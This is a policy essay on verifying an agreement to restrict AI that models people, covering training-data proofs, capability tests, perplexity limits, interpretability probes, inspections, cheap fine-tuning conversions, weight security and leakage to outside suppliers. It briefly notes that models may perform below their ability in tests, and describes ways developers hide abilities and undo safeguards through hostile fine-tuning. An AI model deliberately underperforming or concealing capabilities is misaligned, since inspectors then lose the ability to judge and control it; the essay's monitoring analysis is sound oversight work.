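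Any useful system would know something about people, so inspectors have to show that the system's knowledge stays below an agreed limit. A test alone can't show this, because the model may be able to do better than its score. Inspectors can combine tests with training records, tools for examining what happens inside the model, and access to the company's staff and computers.

### What 300 failures establish

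Suppose an inspector gives a model 300 tasks that require knowledge of people, and it fails them all. Let p be the chance that it succeeds on a task of this type. If the tasks are independent, the chance of 300 failures is (1 − p)^300, which falls below 5% once p exceeds about 1%. The inspector can therefore be 95% confident that the success rate is at most about 1%. In general, if a model fails all n independent tasks, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is about 3/n, because (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−pn) and e^(−3) is about 0.05. Lowering the bound to 0.1% therefore requires about 3,000 tasks, all of them failed.

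The bound is much weaker if the model can guess. A model with no information about people would get about half of two-choice questions right. If a model gets 150 out of 300 right, its true accuracy could still be almost 55%, which is what it would score if it could answer nearly one question in ten without guessing and guessed the rest. Showing that it can answer at most one in 100 without guessing would take about 27,000 questions.

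If 300 tasks come from ten story templates, and a model always solves or fails all the tasks from a template together, the inspector has only ten results and the bound is 26%.

Even a good bound applies only to the kind of task the inspector used and the level of elicitation, or effort put into drawing out everything the model can do. A model that fails on written stories might still negotiate well. A model may also perform below its ability in tests.

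### Records of the training data

A developer that discards novels, news and conversations still has plenty of data about people. A scientific paper in which a result is described as surprising shows what its readers expected. An explanation of why neither patients nor doctors knew who was getting the real drug shows that expectations affect what people report. Code comments describe what confused the last programmer. Even code without comments contains some psychology. For example, some online shops ignore a second click on the "Pay" button because impatient people click twice.

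Dialogue contains far more information about people, because each question shows what one person doesn't know and each answer shows what another thinks they need. Much of the best technical material online is dialogue, such as programmers' forums and discussions of software bugs. Nobody seems to have measured how much a system would learn about modeling people from carefully filtered science and code.

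By the 3/n rule, an auditor who reads 300 random documents and finds nothing about people can conclude that at most about 1% of the collection is about people. In a collection of a billion documents, that could still be 10 million. Software can search the whole collection, but it will miss some documents about people, and it has to model people fairly well to recognise writing about them.

The auditor then needs to know whether the developer really used the data it listed. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, call any method of proving this a "Proof-of-Training-Data". Their approach works roughly like this:

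1. Before training, the developer commits to a random seed, a number that fixes the random choices in the run. It then can't search afterwards for choices that make a false record fit.
2. During training, it saves copies of the model at intervals and records the data it used between them.
3. The verifier picks some of these intervals, repeats the training and checks that the result is nearly the same.
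4. The verifier also checks whether each saved copy predicts recent passages unusually well. Models temporarily overfit to what they have just seen, so a passage without this effect probably wasn't in the data.

In experiments, Choi and colleagues caught many kinds of attempted cheating, including every attack known from earlier research on proofs of this type.

Repeating a whole training run takes about as much computing as the original, so a verifier would normally check a sample. Suppose a run has 1,000 segments and A has secretly added human text to ten of them. A verifier that repeats 50 random segments has about a 40% chance of picking at least one of the ten. A 95% chance would require repeating about 260, or a quarter of the run. A could also spread the text thinly over all the segments. Computers rarely reproduce training exactly, so the small difference in each segment might pass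 as numerical noise.

The overfitting check works best for data that A listed. The verifier can also test for famous novels or popular forum threads that A left out, but not for private conversations it has never seen.

A truthful record of one run also doesn't rule out a second, secret run. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to find such runs. AI chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they were working on, developers would have to match each snapshot to a declared run, and governments would track chip sales so that nobody could build up a large hidden stock of them.

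*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* relies on similar monitoring. States would find existing chips through supply records, power consumption, intelligence work, on-demand inspections and whistleblowers. Inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to the chips to check whether companies were using them to run existing models or to train new ones. Tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips might later replace some of these inspections.

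This system could probably find a secret rival to ChatGPT, but it might miss a small model that can model people. Sixteen H100 chips, the most the draft lets anyone keep unmonitored, could perform 10^22 operations in about 18 days. The draft requires no approval for training below that amount, which is enough to train a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on roughly a trillion tokens. A restriction agreement would need lower thresholds than a treaty about superintelligence, so more of its inspections would fall on universities and small companies.

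### Tests of reasoning about people

Psychologists use the term "theory of mind" for the ability to reason about what others believe and want. The classic test is a story about a false belief. Anna puts her keys in a drawer and leaves the room, and Ben moves them to a shelf. Where will Anna look for them? A system that tracks only where the keys are answers "the shelf", while one that tracks what Anna knows answers "the drawer".

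Results depend heavily on the test. In 2025 Katja Schlegel and colleagues gave six language models five tests of emotional intelligence, which ask, for example, how someone probably feels in a given situation. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for people in the original studies. The same year, Melanie Sclar and colleagues presented a program that searches for false-belief stories that a particular model finds hard. GPT-4o's accuracy on these stories fell as low as 9%, and a large Llama 3.1 model's fell as low as 0%. Training on such stories raised a model's score on an older test by 27 percentage points.

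Moore and colleagues' earlier version of the o3 persuasion experiment, also from 2025, used OpenAI's o1-preview. They found that people did 11% better than o1-preview when the persuader had to work out what the target knew and wanted. When the experimenters supplied this information, o1-preview did better than people.

These models are old, and newer ones would probably do better. But the 9% is a useful warning, because GPT-4o was the model behind ChatGPT and obviously knew a great deal about people. An inspector who had used only the hardest stories might have concluded that it could barely model people. An inspector's worst mistake is to underestimate a model, but researchers usually design such tests to avoid overestimating one.

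Inspectors can reduce this risk by running the same tests on a general model known to be able to model people. If that model also fails a task, failure on the task is no evidence that A's model cannot model people. Inspectors also need to test a simple statistical program to see how well a system can do without modeling people at all.

The inspector also has to choose tasks the model can understand. A human-blind system may know too little ordinary English to follow a story about Anna's keys, so failing that task might show only that it can't read the story. The inspector could instead show it the moves of players in a simple game, some of whom can't see the whole board, and ask it to predict their next moves. Economic experiments are another good source of tasks, because people's choices about money are already recorded as numbers.

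Tests of persuasion need human participants, which makes them slow and expensive, so inspectors would probably reserve them for models that can write fluently.

### A limit on pretraining loss

Inspectors could also measure how well a model predicts what people write. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) suggests using this kind of measure for a different purpose, to control the pace of AI development. Developers would compare models by pretraining loss or by perplexity, an equivalent measure. Lower values mean better predictions. Developers would agree on minimum values and keep their models above them until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

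A restriction agreement could require each model's loss on a secret, fixed set of conversations to stay above an agreed level, without limiting how low its loss on technical text could fall. A few hundred conversations would give inspectors thousands of small measurements, so lucky guesses would matter very little, although words from the same conversation aren't independent.

The number is hard to compare between companies because it depends on the training data and on the tokenizer, the software that cuts text into pieces for the model (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic each measured loss on their own code, so only the trends are comparable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover, in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), think a third party could fairly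 easily build a shared collection for testing every leading developer's models.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied to Pachocki in December by publishing his company's loss curve and explaining the drawbacks of using loss as a limit. Kaplan notes that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capabilities index, oaoage reports. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. A limit could also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be riskier.

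Under a restriction agreement, A could therefore keep its pretraining loss on conversations high and then teach the model about people through ratings. Inspectors would have to test the finished model as well.

Developers can also manipulate a model's perplexity. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity is infinite and it looks incapable. A developer that wanted its model to seem ignorant of people could use a subtler version of this trick. Auditors would therefore have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to recover abilities the developer had hidden.

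Larsen and colleagues expect auditors to notice blatant cheating. They are less sure about honest borderline cases, such as a company that switches from next-token prediction to another training objective. They would still welcome a perplexity limit as part of a broader set of limits on AI development.

Members would also have to check compliance often, because models can quickly get better at predicting text. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses OpenAI's figures for 13 models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. A fall of 0.1 that would have taken four and a half years now takes less than eight months. According to Mowshowitz, the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI measured loss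 on a small amount of data. A model trained only on technical text might also improve much more slowly at predicting conversations.

### Looking inside the model

Inspectors would ideally examine a model's knowledge directly instead of inferring it from its answers. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, often train a simple program called a probe to read one fact from a model's internal activity, such as whether Anna knows where her keys are. If the probe works, and altering that activity changes the model's answers in the expected way, the inspector has good evidence that the network models people. If the probe fails, the information may still be in another part of the network or in a form the probe can't read.

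Probes can also cause false alarms. Software that runs on many computers has to track which of them hold an out-of-date copy of a file. Reasoning about an out-of-date copy has much the same structure as reasoning about a false belief, so a probe might find this structure in a model trained only on engineering.

Knowledge of people is also hard to separate from everything else a model knows. In 2025 Yuheng Wu and colleagues found that altering as little as 0.001% of a language model's parameters could seriously impair both its theory of mind and its understanding of language. Theory of mind therefore seems to depend on a small number of parameters that are also important for other abilities. A developer that removed them would damage the model, and an inspector who found them couldn't assume that they contained everything the model knew about people.

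Anthropic's researchers don't think their interpretability tools are ready to be relied on this heavily. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, from December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, and that the team would concentrate on safety work that could produce results within 18 months. Work on translating internal activity into text is going better, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

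Anthropic uses interpretability tools to notice when something is present in a model. Proving that a model has no internal model of people would require something closer to a complete account of how it works, a goal the team has moved away from. For now, a restriction agreement should treat interpretability results as possible evidence that a member broke the agreement, but not as proof that it complied.

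### Inspectors inside the company

Inspectors who work inside a company can check things that model tests don't cover, such as whether a second model exists or why somebody ordered a million customer conversations. METR's assessment of Anthropic is the best recent evidence of what a developer will show inspectors, although it dealt with the speed of AI research, not with models of people.

METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, worked on the assessment for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR held about 15 interviews and took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR calling its access to internal data unprecedented. The data included figures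 on pretraining, reinforcement learning and computing power, test scores for internal models, and forecasts for a future model.

Anthropic could decline individual requests. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. That may have been acceptable for a study of research speed, but an inspector checking whether the models can model people would have to test them personally.

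Even this limited access revealed things outsiders couldn't have known. In a public report in August, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the confidential version was less certain and considered a higher figure plausible. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, though it wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but said they might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

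An earlier review shows why inspectors need the raw data rather than a company's summary. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 used a staff survey as evidence that its model couldn't automate research. METR (2026) found that the report had counted one missing answer as a negative. METR accepted that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence that appeared after the model's release. It would probably have disagreed based on the report alone.

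The public saw much less than METR did, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had secured the right to say that Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on it. According to Brinsa, METR still thought readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal", and Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made its work harder to check.

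Like those readers, B would receive a verdict on A without most of the evidence. Some secrecy is useful, because races tend to become more dangerous when competitors know how capable each other's systems are. Evidence about human models should be less commercially sensitive than Anthropic's research data, since no member may sell such models. But A's training records would also contain its technical methods, which A would have good reason to keep from B.

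Members could deal with this by letting B nominate some of the inspectors and giving a court or regulator access to everything the inspectors saw. The agreement should also treat a refused request as a failed inspection. Otherwise, A could refuse the requests that would expose it.

### A quarterly inspection

An inspection procedure for A might combine these methods as follows:

1. Before a training run, A gives the inspectors its data, its code and a sealed commitment to its random seed. They search the data for dialogue and other human material, and read a random sample themselves.
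2. During the run, A saves copies of the model, and the inspectors repeat randomly chosen segments. Every month they compare the total use of A's chips with the runs it has declared.
3. Before A's employees start using the model, the inspectors test it on new tasks alongside a general model. They measure its loss on the secret conversations, try probes, and train it slightly to bring out hidden abilities.
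4. A permanent team interviews staff and can visit any site at short notice. Employees who report a breach get legal protection and a reward.
5. Every quarter, the inspectors publish whether A passed, how many tests they ran and what A refused to show them.

The third step has to come before internal use because a company can benefit from a model long before releasing it. The team has to be permanent because METR needed eleven weeks for one assessment at one company, so inspectors who started a new assessment each quarter would be there almost continuously anyway.

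The detection lag depends on how likely each inspection is to catch a breach. A breach that starts at a random time lasts one and a half months on average before the next quarterly inspection, and each inspection that misses it adds three more. If q is the chance that an inspection catches the breach, the average lag in months is 1.5 + 3(1/q − 1). Nobody knows q, so the values in the table are only illustrative.

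| Chance of catching a breach at each inspection | Average detection lag | Time needed for a 95% chance of discovery |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.25 months | Up to 6 months |
| 50% | 4.5 months | Up to 15 months |
| 20% | 13.5 months | Up to 42 months |

At 20%, the average lag is four and a half quarters, which is short enough for the base example in the payoff model but too long if B needs three more quarters to respond. The formula is also optimistic because it assumes that inspections are independent. If one inspection misses a breach, the procedure probably has a weakness that is likely to make the next inspection miss it too.

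The inspectors would probably find a large secret assistant within a few quarters, because it needs many chips and many people, any of whom could report it. They would be much less likely to find a small model on a few unmonitored chips, or knowledge that a model had picked up from scientific papers and never displayed in a test. A could also retrain a model the week after the inspectors passed it.

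A could also prepare to defect without training anything. Larsen and colleagues warn that under a perplexity limit, companies could keep inventing better training methods and then catch up very quickly once the limit ended. A could likewise collect conversations, design an assistant and hire the people to build it while its models passed every test. Members could ban storing conversations, and inspectors can look for them, but neither can do much about plans that A's employees keep in their heads.

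## Find out how easily a scientific model becomes an assistant

Suppose A's technical model passes an inspection, and the next day A decides to turn it into a general-purpose assistant. A would use fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of data to change what it does. If A first trained the model on general text and then confined it to science, the model has already learned a lot about people, and a little fine-tuning can bring that out. If the original training data included no text about people, A has to fine-tune the model on such text first, which takes far more training.

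### A general model confined to science

The best-known evidence on how little fine-tuning an assistant needs comes from *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023). The researchers took a 65-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA that had only learned to predict text and fine-tuned it on 1,000 requests with good answers, most of them from public websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow. They used no reinforcement learning. People who compared the model's answers to 300 new requests with GPT-4's rated them equal or better in 43% of cases. The training examples contained no dialogues, yet the model could hold a coherent conversation, and adding 30 dialogues made it much better at this.

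Zhou and colleagues concluded that a model learns almost all of its knowledge in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it how to present that knowledge. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on about 750,000 tokens of examples, repeated at most 15 times. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so this took about 4.4 × 10^18 operations, or about three hours on one H100 chip. At $2.50 an hour, that costs less than $10.

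A later check, *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024), found that 1,000 chat examples improve a model's ability much less than 1,000 examples of a particular task. In mathematics, the chat-trained model gave many wrong answers but still won more of the head-to-head comparisons. Chat examples therefore seem to teach an assistant's manner more than new skills. This may be enough for A, because a general model already has most of the skills.

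A could try to suppress the knowledge, but the suppression doesn't last. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that hostile fine-tuning usually undoes such methods within a few dozen steps (updates of the model's parameters). Even the best defences have lasted only several hundred steps when other researchers attacked them. Members should therefore treat any model trained on general text as a potential assistant, however narrow the product it runs in.

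### Models that never saw the material

Removing data before training works better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, without documents about biology that might help somebody make a weapon. Their stricter filter removed the 8% to 9% of documents that contained at least two terms from a long list. The models' other abilities did not get noticeably worse.

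O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the kind of text they had left out. The filtering held up for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as the best defences added after training. They acknowledge that this is "not a very large amount" of fine-tuning, but think that good data might be hard to get. The specialised texts and tests they used had cost an earlier team more than $200,000.

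They also found two weaknesses that matter for human-blind technical AI. A filtered model could still answer questions about the missing biology when the prompt contained the relevant passage. A could likewise put a psychology handbook in the prompt of a model that reads English well, without further training. Filtering also seems to work for precise facts but not for tendencies such as writing toxic text, which a model can learn without seeing any particular document. Knowledge of people probably includes both facts, such as the symptoms of depression, and things more like tendencies, such as a sense of when to apologise.

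Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical content from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. They compared discarding whole documents with removing only the medical tokens. After document filtering, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the compute. After token filtering, it did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute.

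This difference matters for a restriction agreement because stray passages can teach a model a lot. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 learned some French from short quotations in English documents, although its developers meant to train it on English. Similarly, if a member keeps whole scientific papers in its training data, its model could learn about people from remarks in those papers.

The factor of 7,000 measures how much the filter removed, not how hard that is to restore. When Rathi and Radford retrained their largest models on medical text, the token-filtered model needed 13 times as many tokens to catch up as did a model whose medical knowledge they had suppressed after training. Larger models needed less retraining relative to their original training.

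The clearest cost estimates come from biological models. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on protein sequences, leaving viral proteins out of the training data for some models. These filtered models were worse at predicting viral proteins but about as good at predicting other proteins. Retraining them on the missing sequences restored almost all of the lost performance. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one H100, or $47 to $79 at $4 an hour. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would also cost less than $100 for someone who already had the data.

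Their results conflict with Rathi and Radford's on the effect of size, because larger protein models needed more retraining relative to their original training. Nobody yet knows which pattern would hold for a large technical model. But even the case that needed the most retraining took only about 0.4% as many tokens as the original training.

### Moonshot's late filter

The Chinese company Moonshot tried filtering on a much larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, before publishing its weights. It removed security-related data from two later stages of training but kept general coding tasks (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). On Moonshot's own test of exploiting recent software flaws, a version trained with the data solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts. The released version solved 81.0%, still much more than its predecessor, Kimi K3.

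The small effect is weak evidence about filtering from the start of training. The launch post on Kimi's website describes K3.1 Pro as a further-trained version of K3, so Moonshot did not train it from scratch. Moonshot also wanted to avoid publishing a model that was better at hacking than any other, a much easier goal than removing the ability.

The result is more useful as a warning about taking an existing general model and leaving people out of its later training, which a member might want to do because it is much cheaper than starting again. Moonshot's experience suggests that most of the ability would survive, especially where it overlaps with permitted work. Finding a security flaw uses much of the same knowledge as ordinary programming, and designing a usable program requires some knowledge of its users.

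### What changes when the missing subject is people

None of these experiments tested general knowledge about people, which is spread far more widely through text than virology, medicine or hacking. A filter for it would have to remove much more than 9% of an ordinary collection of web documents, and would still miss more than the filters tested.

The data for retraining would also be much easier to find. Libraries and public forums have plenty of text that teaches a model about people, so the shortage O'Brien and colleagues hoped for wouldn't slow A down.

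But A would have much more to restore. Viral proteins are a narrow subject, and the filtered protein models had already learned how proteins work in general. A truly human-blind model might lack everyday English as well as psychology. It would probably need far more than 300 million tokens to become a good assistant, though nobody has measured how many.

### The cost of a conversion

Suppose A has a human-blind model with 30 billion parameters and trains it on 100 billion tokens of novels, news and conversations, more than 300 times as many as in *Deep Ignorance*. This takes about

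6 × (3 × 10^10) × 10^11 = 1.8 × 10^22 operations.

A chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second would take 12,500 hours, costing roughly $30,000 at $2.50 an hour. Under Maiwald and colleagues' less favourable assumptions about price and efficiency, the cost would be about $60,000. If A trained the model on 15 trillion tokens, the original training took 150 times as much computing and cost about $4.7 million.

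The table shows how the result depends on the number of tokens. The last column uses the limit on unmonitored chips in MIRI's draft treaty.

| Further training tokens | Chip-hours | Cost | Time on 1,000 chips | Time on 16 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 1,250 | $3,000 | 1¼ hours | 3 days |
| 100 billion | 12,500 | $31,000 | 12½ hours | 33 days |
| 1 trillion | 125,000 | $310,000 | 5 days | 11 months |
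| 15 trillion (as in the original training) | 1,875,000 | $4.7 million | 11 weeks | 13 years |

The cost rises in proportion to the number of parameters a model uses for each token. Many of the largest models use only a small share of their parameters at a time, so the example also roughly fits some models with a trillion parameters in total, although these need more chips to hold all their parameters.

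These figures cover one successful training run. They exclude failed runs and the labor of collecting and cleaning the text. A would also have to mix in technical data to keep the model from losing scientific knowledge, as Maiwald and colleagues saw a small loss of this kind. The model would then need reinforcement learning to compete with assistants that outsiders sell, which could easily cost more than the conversion. Serving millions of users would take much more computing.

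Members could replace the guess of 100 billion tokens with a measurement. Inspectors would convert small technical models of several sizes in a sealed facility, record how much text each needed to match a general model at predicting conversations, and then delete the models. If a supposedly human-blind model caught up after a few hundred steps, it had probably learned about people before the conversion.

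### How fast a member could break out

People who work on nuclear agreements use "breakout time" for the time a state needs to build a weapon once it decides to. For a restriction agreement, it is the time A needs to produce a working assistant once it decides to defect. The computation needed to convert the model would take a day to a few weeks, so A could easily finish it between two quarterly inspections. Building a product that people will pay for would probably take months, but A can do much of that work in advance.

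Easy conversion also helps B, because B can convert its own model just as fast. If B's response takes one quarter instead of three, the agreement in the base example holds with a detection lag of up to five quarters instead of three.

This makes cheating less profitable but doesn't make the agreement safer in every respect. A few weeks of training would turn any member's technical model into a human model, so the safety benefit could disappear quickly after a breakdown. B would also respond more slowly than A if only A had secretly collected data and designed a product. And a thief who obtained the weights could convert the model without paying for the original training.

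### Guard the weights

Members should at least agree not to publish the weights of large technical models, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Withholding the weights would be a real loss to science. Maiwald and colleagues note that developers typically publish the weights of specialised biological models, and many laboratories depend on them. The ban could exempt small, single-domain models. A 3-billion-parameter protein model has not been trained on sentences, so converting it into an assistant would hardly be easier than training a small language model from scratch.

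Secrecy protects the weights from outsiders but not from A, which owns them. Casper and colleagues discuss some techniques that members might adapt to restrain A. Hardware locking ties a model to particular secure chips, so an inspector might be able to control which training runs A can start. Split deployment keeps part of a model on somebody else's computers, so A couldn't run or retrain the whole model alone. But locking needs highly specialised hardware, and splitting slows the model down. If the hidden part is small, attackers can easily reconstruct it, and researchers don't know how well large models would resist this. A could also keep a full copy from before the locking or splitting, so inspectors would have to control the weights from the start of training.

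### Make the model resist retraining

Developers can also try to train a model to resist later changes. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) concludes that current safeguards of this type typically fail against the full range of possible changes, which includes fine-tuning, editing weights and merging models. *TamperBench* (2026) points out that studies are also hard to compare because they use different attacks and measures.

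Even a large improvement in resistance might not stop a developer. If the $30,000 conversion became ten times as expensive, it would still cost far less than a company such as OpenAI earns in an hour. The added resistance would be a bigger obstacle to a thief with 16 chips, who would need almost a year instead of a month.

Many of these methods also pose a problem for human-blind AI in particular, because they train the model on examples of the material it should resist, which would include text about people. Data filtering avoids this and has lasted longer in tests, so it is the better choice, although someone determined can still undo it by retraining the model.

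### Monitor fine-tuning

Monitoring can't reliably catch a developer converting a general model into an assistant, because a run of three chip-hours is too small to notice. Converting a human-blind model is more visible, but a company with 100,000 chips could supply the 12,500 chip-hours needed in seven and a half minutes. Inspectors who only compare total chip use with declared runs would almost certainly miss a run that short, so they would need a record of every substantial run.

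The example uses 1.8 × 10^22 operations, just above the level at which MIRI's draft requires approval, so A could avoid the rule by using half as much text or splitting the run in two. A restriction agreement could set the threshold at 10^21 operations and count all further training of the same model toward it. A could then train the 30-billion-parameter model on only about 5.6 billion tokens before having to show inspectors the data. This would not affect most academic work, since even Maiwald and colleagues' most compute-intensive retraining took about a fortieth of the threshold.

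A threshold of this kind only works if the model starts out human-blind. Members therefore have a strong reason to train from scratch on filtered data, even though confining a general model to science would be much cheaper. Filtering makes a conversion large enough that inspectors have a chance of detecting it, though it won't prevent one.

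## Deal with suppliers outside the agreement

Inspectors can watch only the companies that let them in. An outsider such as company C can openly sell an assistant to the people A and B no longer serve. The share of the forgone activity that outsiders take over is called leakage, a term from climate policy, where a carbon tax in one country can push steelmaking into another.

### How much leakage the agreement survives

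Call this share λ. In the worked example, a member values the avoided harm at 12 per quarter. If outsiders supply λ of what the members forgo, the avoided harm falls to 12(1 − λ), so complying is worth

c = 10 + 12(1 − λ) = 22 − 12λ.

If d is 40 and n is 18, c is larger than n only when λ is below one third. If λ is above one third, A prefers a breakdown, no matter how patient A is or how fast the inspectors work.

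Smaller amounts of leakage also weaken the agreement. With λ at 10%, it survives a detection lag of four quarters instead of six, and with λ at 25%, it survives a lag of only one quarter.

Holding d and n fixed is too pessimistic in one respect, because A can't have the market to itself if C already sells a good assistant. Suppose λ is a quarter and competition from C lowers d to 30 and n to 16. The ratio (d − c)/(d − n) is then 11/14, or 0.79, and the agreement survives a lag of seven quarters, which is longer than it could survive with no leakage. Outsiders therefore reduce both the benefit of complying and the temptation to cheat. If everyone could get an excellent assistant for free, members would have little reason to defect, but the agreement would achieve little.

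A designer estimating λ should measure danger as well as customers. If C's assistant understands people poorly, it could serve 30% of the users and cause much less than 30% of the harm. But if a single system with a detailed model of people brings back most of the danger, C could push λ above one third with a small market share.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Outsiders that publish their models' weights are the hardest to deal with. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured these models' lag on an index of general ability in days since a closed model first reached the same score. On December 3, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights in November, but the lag grows daily until somebody releases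 a better open model.

The research group Epoch AI found that open-weight models lag closed ones by six to seven months in cybersecurity, compared with an average of four months in general ability since January 2026. In October, Barry compared Z.ai's GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. GLM-5.3 scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), though Mantell and Stewart (2026) warn in *The Epoch Brief* that some scores rest on only a few tests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, gives a lag of four to seven months for two slightly older models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

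These comparisons use closed models that the public can buy, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Tests may also overstate the abilities of open models. Mantell and Stewart report that when Epoch AI gave six models realistic tasks from its own work, the open-weight ones struggled even with well-defined tasks. None of the indexes separately measures how well a model understands people, so members would have to measure the lag in that ability themselves, perhaps with the tests their inspectors already use.

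### Why nobody can take the weights back

A downloaded model runs without contacting its developer. Moonshot could delete Kimi from its website or go out of business, and every existing copy would keep working. The developer also can't add safeguards to those copies later. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* cites an evaluation in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or risky biology tasks.

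There are also far too many copies to find. Alibaba's Qwen models had three billion downloads in six months, according to *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026). The number of users must be much smaller, because automated systems download the same files repeatedly, but one surviving copy is enough to make more.

Developers can leave dangerous material out of a model before publishing it, as Moonshot tried to do with hacking, but suppliers outside the agreement have no commercial reason to leave out knowledge of people.

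### Copying a model through its answers

Outsiders stay close behind partly through distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model a large number of requests, records the answers, and trains its own model to answer in the same way. The Star's *US tech giants unite to combat model copying in China* (2026) notes that this often costs much less than building an original model.

Distillation should work well for human models, because an assistant's answers about quarrels, job applications and grief show directly how a capable system deals with people. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. At 1,000 tokens per exchange, that would be 16 billion tokens, more than 20,000 times as much text as Zhou and colleagues needed to turn LLaMA into an assistant.

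OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now share information about such attempts through the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit they founded with Microsoft in 2023. According to The Star, American officials estimate that unauthorised distillation costs American developers billions of dollars in profit a year. Fudan University (2026) counters that distillation is a widely accepted technique that Americans have begun to call theft. Both have a point, since developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones and object mainly when a competitor distils their models without permission.

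This cooperation is evidence that rivals will act together against outsiders. But it protects their revenue, so it is little evidence of whether they would give up revenue under a restriction agreement.

If members stopped selling assistants, outsiders would lose the best models they learn from. *America First* similarly argues that American companies could slow foreign progress by holding back their own releases, if foreign releases depend on what publicly available American models can do. The essay admits that this is speculation and proposes measuring how much of each foreign release depends on American models. If that dependence is high, leakage under a restriction agreement would stop getting worse once the members left the market.

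But outsiders would keep the answers they have already collected, and could train their models on each other's answers. They would also gain the members' users, more than a billion people who would need a new assistant. Those users' conversations would help C, instead of A, improve its assistant and attract more users.

### The floor under an agreement

In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (June 2026), the security writer Tom Uren argued that better open models had made it largely pointless to debate who should have access to Anthropic's Mythos, and that governments can no longer keep powerful hacking tools from malicious users. The same reasoning applies to assistants. No rule for members can stop people from using open models they have already downloaded, and such models are fairly capable. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found the best open model three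 points behind the closed leader on one index, at 60% of the price.

However, the weights alone don't give most people an assistant. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they would fill the memory of 14 H100 chips, which cost more than $400,000 at the price in MIRI's draft treaty. Most people would therefore need a company to run the model for them, and governments can find and regulate companies. Smaller models run on a laptop but are less capable.

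Quality also limits how far open models can replace closed ones. The newsletter Interconnects AI argues that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, so open ones are always catching up. Its *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will spread mostly in repetitive automation, while closed developers may benefit from training directly on users' feedback.

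This argument is good for today's market but weaker for the market after the agreement. Someone who can buy Claude may not want Kimi, but if Claude is no longer available, Kimi only has to be better than no assistant. Current market shares would therefore underestimate leakage, probably by a lot.

An agreement could cover only systems stronger than today's. Members would accept that people will keep using current open-weight assistants, and would try to prevent models that understand people much better. Leakage would start near zero because no outsider has such a model yet. It would rise as outsiders improved, so members would still have to slow them down or persuade them to join.

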